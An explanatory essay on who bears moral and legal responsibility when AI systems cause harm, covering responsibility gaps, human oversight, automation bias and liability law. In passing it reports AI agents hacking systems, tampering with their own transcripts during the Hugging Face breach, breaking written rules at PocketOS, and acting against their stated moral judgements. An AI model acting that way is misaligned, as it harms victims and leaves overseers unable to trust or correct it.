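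List agrees that the absence of a guilty person isn't enough to make a company responsible. A hurricane can do damage for which nobody is responsible, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. The claim that companies nearly always have an excuse is less convincing. Bhargava and Velasquez compare a company's members to an evil neuroscientist who takes control of somebody's brain. But the members are parts of the company, and they work under rules that others wrote and that may outlast them. In the ferry example, the officers didn't impose their view on the company, since most of them disagreed with the verdict.

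Their contrast between companies and AI systems was also clearer in 2019 than it is now. They wrote that AI agents are not made up of other agents and do not need to act through them. In the Hugging Face breach, about 700 agents took part in one attack, and many took assignments from one another. A group like that could face its own discursive dilemma, adopting a plan that most of its agents would reject. But it would still have no human members who could understand a court's judgement and reform the group.

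### List's argument for parity

List disagrees and thinks companies show how an AI system could be responsible. In his account, an agent is anything that has goals, forms some picture of the world and acts on the two together. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also meet his conditions of moral judgement, information and control. Well-organised companies can meet these conditions, so an agent doesn't have to be human to meet them. List sees nothing about electronic hardware that would prevent an AI system from meeting them too. He suggests that a company is already a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of chips.

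He uses Pettit's word "conversable" for an agent whose actions other people can challenge by giving it moral reasons. Unlike a flood, a company is conversable because people can write to it with a complaint, and its ethics committee can consider the complaint and change a policy.

A reviewer of List's paper objected that a company may be conversable only because the people in it are. List replies that it doesn't matter how an agent becomes conversable, as long as it is. The reply is reasonable, but if every conversable company has conversable members, then companies show only that a group of people can be responsible as a group, not that something without any people in it can be. An AI system might still meet List's conditions, but the evidence would have to come from the system itself.

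List did not claim that any AI system at the time was truly conversable. Today's models are far better at discussing moral reasons, but his conditions also require an agent to respond appropriately to its own moral judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol's honest answers to Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas seem to have had little influence on what it did in their programming tasks. A company whose ethics committee had this little influence on its staff would also struggle to meet List's conditions.

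AI systems have some advantages over companies. A single instance can decide without a committee vote, and its transcript may record every step it took. Evidence of what a company decided is often scattered among people who don't remember it or don't want to discuss it. In the sugar case, someone had destroyed the original claims for the rebates, and a book of entries disappeared around the time the clerk in charge of it left. METR's investigators, by contrast, could read reasoning that OpenAI's agents had produced during the attack, although the agents had tampered with some of the transcripts.

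A company is better than an AI system at keeping its commitments over time. A contract still binds the company after everyone who negotiated it has left. The company's name, files and bank account remain, and the new staff know that a court will hold the company to what their predecessors signed. The next instance of a model, by contrast, may have no record of a promise that an earlier one made.

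### An AI system as a shield

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, accepts that a state could make AI systems legal persons but argues that none should at present. He thinks the comparison with companies fails partly because investigators can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human beings, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to the people who made it. He also fears that makers would use the legal personhood of their AI systems to avoid liability. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which might own nothing.

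The argument about tracing seems too generous to companies. The inquiry into the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could trace the sinking to many people, but to no one whose guilt seemed proportionate to it. Opacity also varies among AI systems. A firm that keeps full logs may understand what its agent did better than a large company understands a decision it made ten years ago.

The argument about shields is stronger, though companies raise the same problem. People can set up a company with few assets and let it take the risks. If they use it for fraud or injustice, a court can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay. But Chesterman points out that the law already struggles with the abuse of limited liability. He expects AI systems to make the abuse worse, because engineers could build a system to act autonomously and then deny that they controlled it.

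Pettit has almost the opposite worry about companies, that if nobody holds them responsible, people will set them up to do harm without anyone being fully responsible for it. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that anyone who creates an organisation for that purpose is responsible for creating it. The same answer applies to a manufacturer that avoids responsibility by shifting it to a car with no money, but the pedestrian would have to prove what the manufacturer intended, and would still need someone to pay the hospital in the meantime.

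List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. Regulators could also require assets or insurance in advance to cover any damage. With present systems, the representative would meet nearly all of these requirements. It would have the registered name and the money, and if it was a company, it would employ people who could explain what went wrong and fix it. Regulators could adopt this rule without first deciding whether the AI system itself was responsible for anything.

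## Holding individual people responsible for what the system did

When an AI system does serious harm, people usually look for someone to blame, such as the engineer who built it, the manager who ordered its use or the employee who was supposed to monitor it. Each of them may have a good excuse. Many philosophers worry that sometimes all of them will, so that nobody deserves blame for a harm that seems to call for it. They call this a responsibility gap.

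### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced the idea of such a gap by describing how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns their house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

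A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The lift hadn't malfunctioned either, because it learns by trial and error and some errors are part of how it works.

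Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial. Sparrow considers trying the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine, and finds none of these options satisfactory.

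The two papers support roughly the same argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When an autonomous system causes harm, the people who made it, ordered its use and operated it sometimes lacked that control or foresight.
3. The system itself can't deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the harms that autonomous systems cause.

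Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so society will have to face the responsibility gap. Sparrow, by contrast, thinks armies should not use autonomous weapons, because the least we owe our enemies is that somebody takes responsibility for killing them.

Nobody deserves blame for a storm either, but few people find that troubling. *Responsibility Gaps* describes a test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that explains the difference. There is a responsibility gap only if something with at least minimal agency caused the harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Sparrow's bombing meets these conditions, but a storm doesn't because it has no agency.

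### Whether people really lack control and foresight

The first premise is plausible only if control exercised before the harm counts. A drunk driver may be unable to stop the car swerving, but we blame them for deciding to drive. Similarly, a developer who can't predict everything an agent will do can still decide whether to release it. *Responsibility Gaps* reports that, for this reason, Peter Königs calls the gap a "philosophical mirage". In his view, the harm results from reckless or malicious developers or users.

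The incidents of 2026 mostly support Königs. The person who ran the Rathbun agent had told it to stop asking for guidance, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. These people could not have predicted exactly what happened, but they had chances to prevent it.

His reply doesn't work when the risk was worth taking. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and a self-driving system would kill 40. Its makers test it thoroughly, publish the remaining risk and release it. Releasing it was not reckless, since 60 more people a year would have died without it, but 40 families will still want to know whom to blame. Matthias gives an example with the same structure, in which a program diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false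 alarms. If a false alarm badly frightens a healthy patient, no one is obviously to blame.

Sparrow also supports the second premise by claiming that if a machine acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This isn't true of people, since someone who hires a contract killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer acted freely. The claim also makes the third premise harder to defend, because a machine with enough autonomy to relieve its commander of responsibility seems able to bear responsibility itself. Sparrow answers that such machines would probably fall somewhere between mere mechanisms and full moral agents. Matthias doesn't need this answer, because his argument requires only that the maker can't predict what the machine will do, and many unpredictable things deserve no blame.

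Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. This answer works well for an officer who sent out a weapon with a bad record. It is less convincing for the first atrocity by a weapon that had passed every test, because the chain of command identifies the officer in charge without showing that they did anything wrong.

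### Many answerable people instead of none

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real difficulty is an abundance of people who are responsible, in the sense of being answerable. He considers people answerable for a harm if they contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to call this bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

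Kiener then imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds it up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, and so are any testers, designers and regulators who contributed to it. He thinks this creates a dilemma, because victims can't realistically question everybody, and it would be unjust to single out a few.

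The dilemma seems manageable if people owe only an explanation. A public inquiry can collect explanations from thirty people, and being asked first is not very unfair.

It is less clear that Kiener has closed the gap, since the original argument was about blame and his lorry driver isn't blameworthy. He replies that once people answer properly for what they did, it is hard to see what blame would add, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault. That may well be right about Carol and Dan, but in Sparrow's case, the dead soldiers' relatives would be asked to accept honest explanations for something that would have put a human pilot on trial.

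### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers think a person can close the responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, understands this as a commander accepting blame and punishment in advance, and rejects it. He proposes instead that people can make themselves answerable for a harm by declaring that they are, before or after it happens, much as they can give permission by consenting.

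Commanders who agreed in advance to take the blame for whatever a weapon did would have a strong reason to refuse weapons they didn't trust. But it is doubtful that volunteering can make anyone blameworthy. A mother who pays her son's speeding fine doesn't become guilty of speeding. A careless commander is already responsible, so there is no responsibility gap to fill, and punishing a careful one would be unfair. Sparrow, quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), similarly objects that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

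Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for what their systems do, even though they are not to blame. When a child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, and we would think badly of them if they only scolded the child. Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Engineers choose the training data, decide what the training rewards and judge when it is finished, so their choices are part of whatever the system does. They therefore ought to apologise for any harm it causes, explain it and try to put it right.

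The comparison with parents is convincing for a small team but weaker for one of the hundreds of people who work on a large model, because for Goetze the duty depends on how central the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who spent three months on one part of the training may be more like a citizen whose government has done something shameful. Goetze thinks such a citizen usually has a weaker reason to take responsibility than a parent does.

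None of this fully addresses cases where the harm is very large and everyone was careful. Suppose a well-tested hospital system gives the wrong doses one night and 40 patients die. An inquiry finds that nobody was careless. The families can get a truthful explanation, a sincere apology and a repaired system, but there is nobody they can justifiably blame, and no engineer could afford to compensate them all.

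People have long disagreed about whether the missing blame matters. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in the technology, and that much depends on how important feelings like resentment are. Danaher has suggested that some gaps are welcome, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine spares people the anguish of making it. This helps the doctor who would otherwise have had to choose, but it does little for the patients' families.

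They could also reasonably ask who decided that their relatives should run this risk. Matthias's answer is that society as a whole accepts a risky technology because its benefits seem greater, but a whole society can't be questioned at an inquest. He has since been more specific, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Twenty ways for accountability to fail

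Nguyen and colleagues looked for the conditions under which nobody can be accountable "regardless of effort". They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, seven legal and seven sociotechnical. They identified 20 conditions in nine categories, then looked for each one in public documents about OpenClaw, the software behind the Rathbun agent.

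| Category | Conditions | Found in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of actors | Too many people in one organisation; too many organisations; agents that create or train others; firms too powerful for the rules | 4 of 4 |
| Sanctions | The actor is not a legal person; it is not a natural person; people simply assume that sanctions are impossible | 3 of 3 |
| Regulation | Unclear law; practitioners who don't know or use the standards | 2 of 2 |
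| Ambiguity | Decisions nobody can explain; outcomes nobody can trace | 2 of 2 |
| Moral incapacity | The actor lacks the capacities that responsibility requires | 1 of 1 |
| Time | Systems too fast to oversee; safeguards that decay | 2 of 2 |
| Displacement | Shifting blame; deferring to the machine; treating it as a person; responsibility without authority | 3 of 4 |
| Ideology | Claims that AI is inevitable or ungovernable | 0 of 1 |
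| Economics | Putting profit before accountability | 0 of 1 |

The total of 17 out of 20 is hard to interpret, although it sounds very bad. Several of the conditions hold for almost any AI system, since no current model is a natural person or can feel remorse. A bank's chatbot would meet them too, even though its customers know whom to sue. Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw partly because it had already been involved in a public incident, and they acknowledge that its unusual autonomy may have raised the count. They found their papers by searching one database for variations of "unaccountable", which was likely to turn up failures of accountability. One researcher coded all the interviews, though the others reviewed the results.

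"Regardless of effort" also overstates the findings. Nguyen and colleagues accept that new rules or incentives could in principle remove most of the conditions. They think only a few cannot be remedied, such as a machine's inability to experience punishment. One interviewee responded to that example by saying, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog."

The interviews revealed a serious problem that the papers had missed. Twenty passages described practitioners who were unaware of the accountability standards for their work or had no practical contact with them. Training could reduce this problem considerably.

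### A theorem about shares of responsibility

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to prove mathematically that accountability becomes impossible when AI agents are autonomous enough. They consider groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, such as when a doctor corrects an AI system's recommendations and her corrections feed back into the system. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, which both people and AI agents can have, and lay down four rules.

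1. Anyone with a share must have had a causal effect on the outcome.
2. Nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they knew and did.
3. At least one share must be larger than some minimum.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

Each AI agent in the loop gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score multiplies how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop and n the number of members, human and artificial. The key step is a lemma stating that no member can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second rule, no share can then be larger than 1 − Λ, so all the shares together come to at most n(1 − Λ). They have to add up to 1, which is impossible if

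Λ > 1 − 1/n

In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each member can have a share of at most 0.3, and 10 per cent of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

None of the paper's three main examples crosses the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175, a group of trading agents scores 0.621, and a government office has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga chose these figures themselves. They also simulated 3,000 random systems, which confirmed that the formulas agree with one another but did not show that the formulas describe any real system.

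The rules can conflict with ordinary judgments about responsibility. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins it, fires at a stranger and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the second rule limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. Nobody else was involved, so the other five-sixths belongs to no one, yet almost everyone would hold him fully responsible. The impossibility can therefore arise without AI, because the rules treat responsibility as a kind of probability.

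The second rule also rewards inattention, because someone who never checks what their agent is doing can foresee less and so gets a smaller share of the responsibility. Courts and most moral theories avoid this by basing responsibility on what the person should have known.

Kiener would reject the fourth rule. He agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people join in. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, both are fully responsible for the death.

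Even the lemma is doubtful. Its argument is that members of the loop can't predict the result because they know little about what the others will do. But if a trading system loses money 95 per cent of the time, anyone can predict a loss without knowing anything about the individual trades. The model also assumes a fixed network, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face breach kept passing work to one another in new combinations.

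Tibebu and Shemtaga sensibly point out that an audit after the event doesn't help the people working with an agent to foresee what it will do, but a tool that shows them the agent's plans in advance might.

### The moral crumple zone

One way to avoid a gap is to make a person approve everything the system does. Matthias thought this would often defeat the purpose, since a clinic with an expert to check every diagnosis wouldn't need the program. Sparrow expected armies to require human approval at first and then drop it as the pace of battle increased.

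The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the firms behind it. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light seemed to show that it was closed, because the light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame.

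A moral crumple zone is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, because someone gets the blame despite having had little control. But both can arise when responsibility is hard to trace through a large organisation, since that difficulty can leave no one clearly responsible or make it tempting to blame the person who was operating the system.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the car made a mistake.

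The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the car detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking fitted by the manufacturer, Volvo, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other.

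Vasquez had been looking down and looked up too late. Investigators concluded that a television programme was streaming on her phone, though her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to it and had been reading work messages on another device. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It added that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

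Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked. The Safety Board thought that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But other people decided that the car would wait a second before reacting and that one operator was enough. Those decisions affected every car in the programme, not just hers, and none of the people who made them faced a criminal charge.

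### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Psychologists had warned for decades that people are bad at the job Uber gave Vasquez. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to watch an automated engine monitor while they did two other tasks. People noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 80 per cent when its reliability kept changing, presumably because they trusted it less.

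Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The aid made students worse at noticing what was on their own instruments. When it gave no prompt, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it.

Experts are better at catching a system's mistakes, but they still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced and about 46 per cent for the most experienced.

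The researchers planted the errors in these three studies, and the participants knew that no patient or passenger would suffer. People may take more care in real work, but real failures are usually much rarer than planted ones, which makes it harder to stay alert. None of the studies involved an AI agent, which may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result.

A supervisor who catches 59 per cent of failures is still worth having, but a company that relies on such supervisors should expect them to miss about 410 of every thousand failures across its fleet of machines. It would be strange to explain each of these as one employee's lapse. The company can predict the total far better than any supervisor can predict when their own attention will fail.

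### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known law on human oversight, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

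These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for design, so it is harder to treat the overseer as the only safeguard. But it relies on abilities that people often lack. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect. Warning overseers about over-reliance doesn't eliminate it, and a stop button would not have helped Vasquez unless she had been looking at the road.

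Regulators could ask for evidence that oversight works. A provider could plant errors in a system's output, at a realistic rate and during ordinary shifts, and measure how many the overseers catch. If they caught 20 per cent, the provider would have to redesign the job or stop counting oversight as a safeguard. The figure would also help a court decide whether an overseer who missed an error had been careless or had done about as well as anyone could.

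## Holding companies liable

A victim who can't find a blameworthy person can still sue a company. Courts can make the company pay without deciding whether its AI system intended or understood anything. They can treat what the system said as the company's own words, compare the system to an employee, or treat it as a faulty product.

### The company's own words

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the chatbot linked to a page on the site that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

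Moffatt took the case to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal summarized the airline's argument as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, attributes the phrase to Air Canada itself. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it owed Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but no company seems likely to try the same argument soon.

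In June 2026 a German court reached a similar conclusion about the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The court rejected a defence that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier explains that a list of links mostly directs people to what others have written, and US law protects internet companies from liability for other people's words. A summary, however, rewrites those words, as a newspaper article does.

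Schneier calculates that if 10 per cent of summaries contain a mistake, Google produces 16,000 faulty ones every second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower. Most of the mistakes are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

These rulings treat an AI system's words as the company's own, but a claimant may still have to show that the company was careless. Mark Walters failed to show this in his case against OpenAI. The rulings also don't help much when an AI agent breaks into a computer or deletes a database.

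### Answering for an agent that isn't a person

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of the job. Schneier thinks the law should likewise treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Like Ayres and Balkin, he worries that companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing their staff with software.

As in the Hugging Face breach, an owner can't be held liable for a legal wrong by its AI agent, because the agent can't commit one. Similarly, an employer owes nothing if its delivery driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a cyclist, because the driver did nothing wrong.

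Courts can stretch the rule to make an employer liable for someone whom the victim has no right to sue. In the English case *Broom v. Morgan* (1953), a pub manager's carelessness injured his wife, who also worked there. At the time a wife couldn't sue her husband for this, but the court still made their employer pay. The husband had been careless, though, and the law only protected him from his wife's claim. Software is in a different position because it has no duty to be careful.

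Some judges in that period went further and suggested that an employee's acts count as the employer's own, a theory that would suit AI agents very well. The House of Lords rejected it a few years later, but legislators could revive it by making a company liable whenever its AI agent does something that would be a wrong if an employee did it.

An American case about recruitment software avoids the problem because the alleged agent is the software's supplier, a company that can owe duties and break them. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, and got none. He sued Workday for discrimination, and in July 2024 a federal court allowed his claim that Workday was acting as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminated, but it shows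 that when employers delegate a decision to software, the supplier may be answerable for it as well.

### The maker of a faulty product

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, toward a T-junction in Florida when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went straight through the junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot had been on the accelerator.

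In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found that the car had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. It assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

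The jury could find both that McGee was careless and that Tesla should have designed the car with careless drivers in mind. After the crash in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors effectively chose between the person and the company.

The law is less settled on whether software is a product when it isn't part of a car. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot had held long conversations with a 14-year-old boy before he killed himself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on the question in that case.

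European law will soon answer it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, whether or not the maker was careless. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts must take account of a product's ability to go on learning after its sale. Matthias's lift, which made an executive late after changing its own settings, would no longer be outside its maker's responsibility just because it had learned. (The executive would still get nothing, because the directive doesn't compensate people for missed meetings.)

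The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely. The maker keeps some defences. One is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though individual countries can restrict this defence.

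But only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, and mainly for injury, damaged private property and lost personal data. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost business data, or Hugging Face. Someone in Shambaugh's position couldn't use it to claim for damage to their reputation either.

### The excuse that the AI acted alone

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a company or person that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't use the defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule came from bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

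The section doesn't remove other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. A company can still argue that it took every reasonable precaution and couldn't have expected what happened, but it can't use the agent's independence as a separate excuse. The California Legislature's analysis places the rule alongside the existing duty to pay for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and a claimant still has to prove that lack of care. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 would have barred Air Canada's argument in a California case, but it wouldn't by itself have made the airline pay.

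Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, wants to get rid of the same excuse without a new law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. He said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and that the man who wields a hammer should suffer the consequences (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

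The hammer comparison fits a user who tells an agent to hack a website, but it fits poorly for the customer who asked for a fitness class and got a hack, because a hammer doesn't choose what to hit. Ferguson's conclusion might hold even without the comparison, since somebody still decides what an agent can access. Brinsa makes this point about PocketOS, where the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access.

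Ferguson's record suggests he wouldn't blame a developer for everything its system does. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson thought the maker of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the tool to break the law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, notes that the FTC under Ferguson later cancelled its order against Rytr. Under the Rytr standard, a case over the Hugging Face breach would depend heavily on how OpenAI's staff interpreted the warnings in May and June.

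Brinsa points out that Ferguson's view isn't law either. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence, and victims often get no money from its cases. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, an official said on 30 September that the agency would demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety.

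### Who pays when everyone was careful

Suppose a developer sells an agent that runs the pumps at chemical plants. Each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it will open the wrong valve and cause a spill that does $60 million of damage, so the expected damage is $300,000 a year. Further testing would cost $500,000 a year and lower the chance to 0.2 per cent. That would reduce the expected damage by only $180,000 a year, so a reasonable developer wouldn't pay for it.

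The agent opens the wrong valve, and the spill kills $60 million worth of fish at a farm downstream. The plant's owner followed every instruction. The developer has $20 million in assets and $25 million in insurance.

| Who bears the loss ($ million) | Negligence | Strict liability | Strict liability with compulsory full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Developer's insurer | 0 | 25 | 60 |
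| Fish farm | 60 | 15 | 0 |

The fish farm bears the whole loss under negligence, and strict liability helps it only until the developer's money runs out. Insurance covers the rest, and the developer pays the premiums and can pass their cost on to the plants that use the agent.

Strict liability wouldn't make the developer pay for the extra testing, because paying for an occasional spill would still be cheaper. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that negligence and strict liability lead to roughly the same precautions, but strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. Suppose the agent brings in $200,000 a year more than it costs to make and run, and nobody else gains from it. Under negligence, the developer keeps selling it. Under strict liability, full insurance would cost at least $300,000, so the developer would withdraw it. That would be a good result,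 since on average the agent does more damage than it is worth.

This depends on courts applying the negligence standard correctly. If the fish farm can't discover which tests the developer skipped, a careless developer may also pay nothing. Under strict liability, the farm doesn't have to prove carelessness, but it must still prove that the agent caused the spill.

### Four proposals

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules for AI. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Others think existing law leaves too many victims without a claim. Four proposals would change that law in quite different ways, though none has been enacted.

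Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The bill would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. For at least some of these claims, victims would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). A company that deploys a system would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Contracts couldn't unreasonably limit this liability, according to the official summary (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*).

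Hawley's second proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers only hacking. He and Senator Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This would let a victim like Hugging Face sue without proving that anyone intended a break-in. It would also come close to making carelessness a crime, because prosecutors could charge a developer over a danger it should have noticed but didn't.

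The rule for operators is stranger. According to 葉, they would be liable if they knew their agent would "recklessly" cause damage by hacking. If the bill uses that word for the agent's conduct, courts will have to decide what it means for software to be reckless, which is the sort of question company liability is supposed to avoid.

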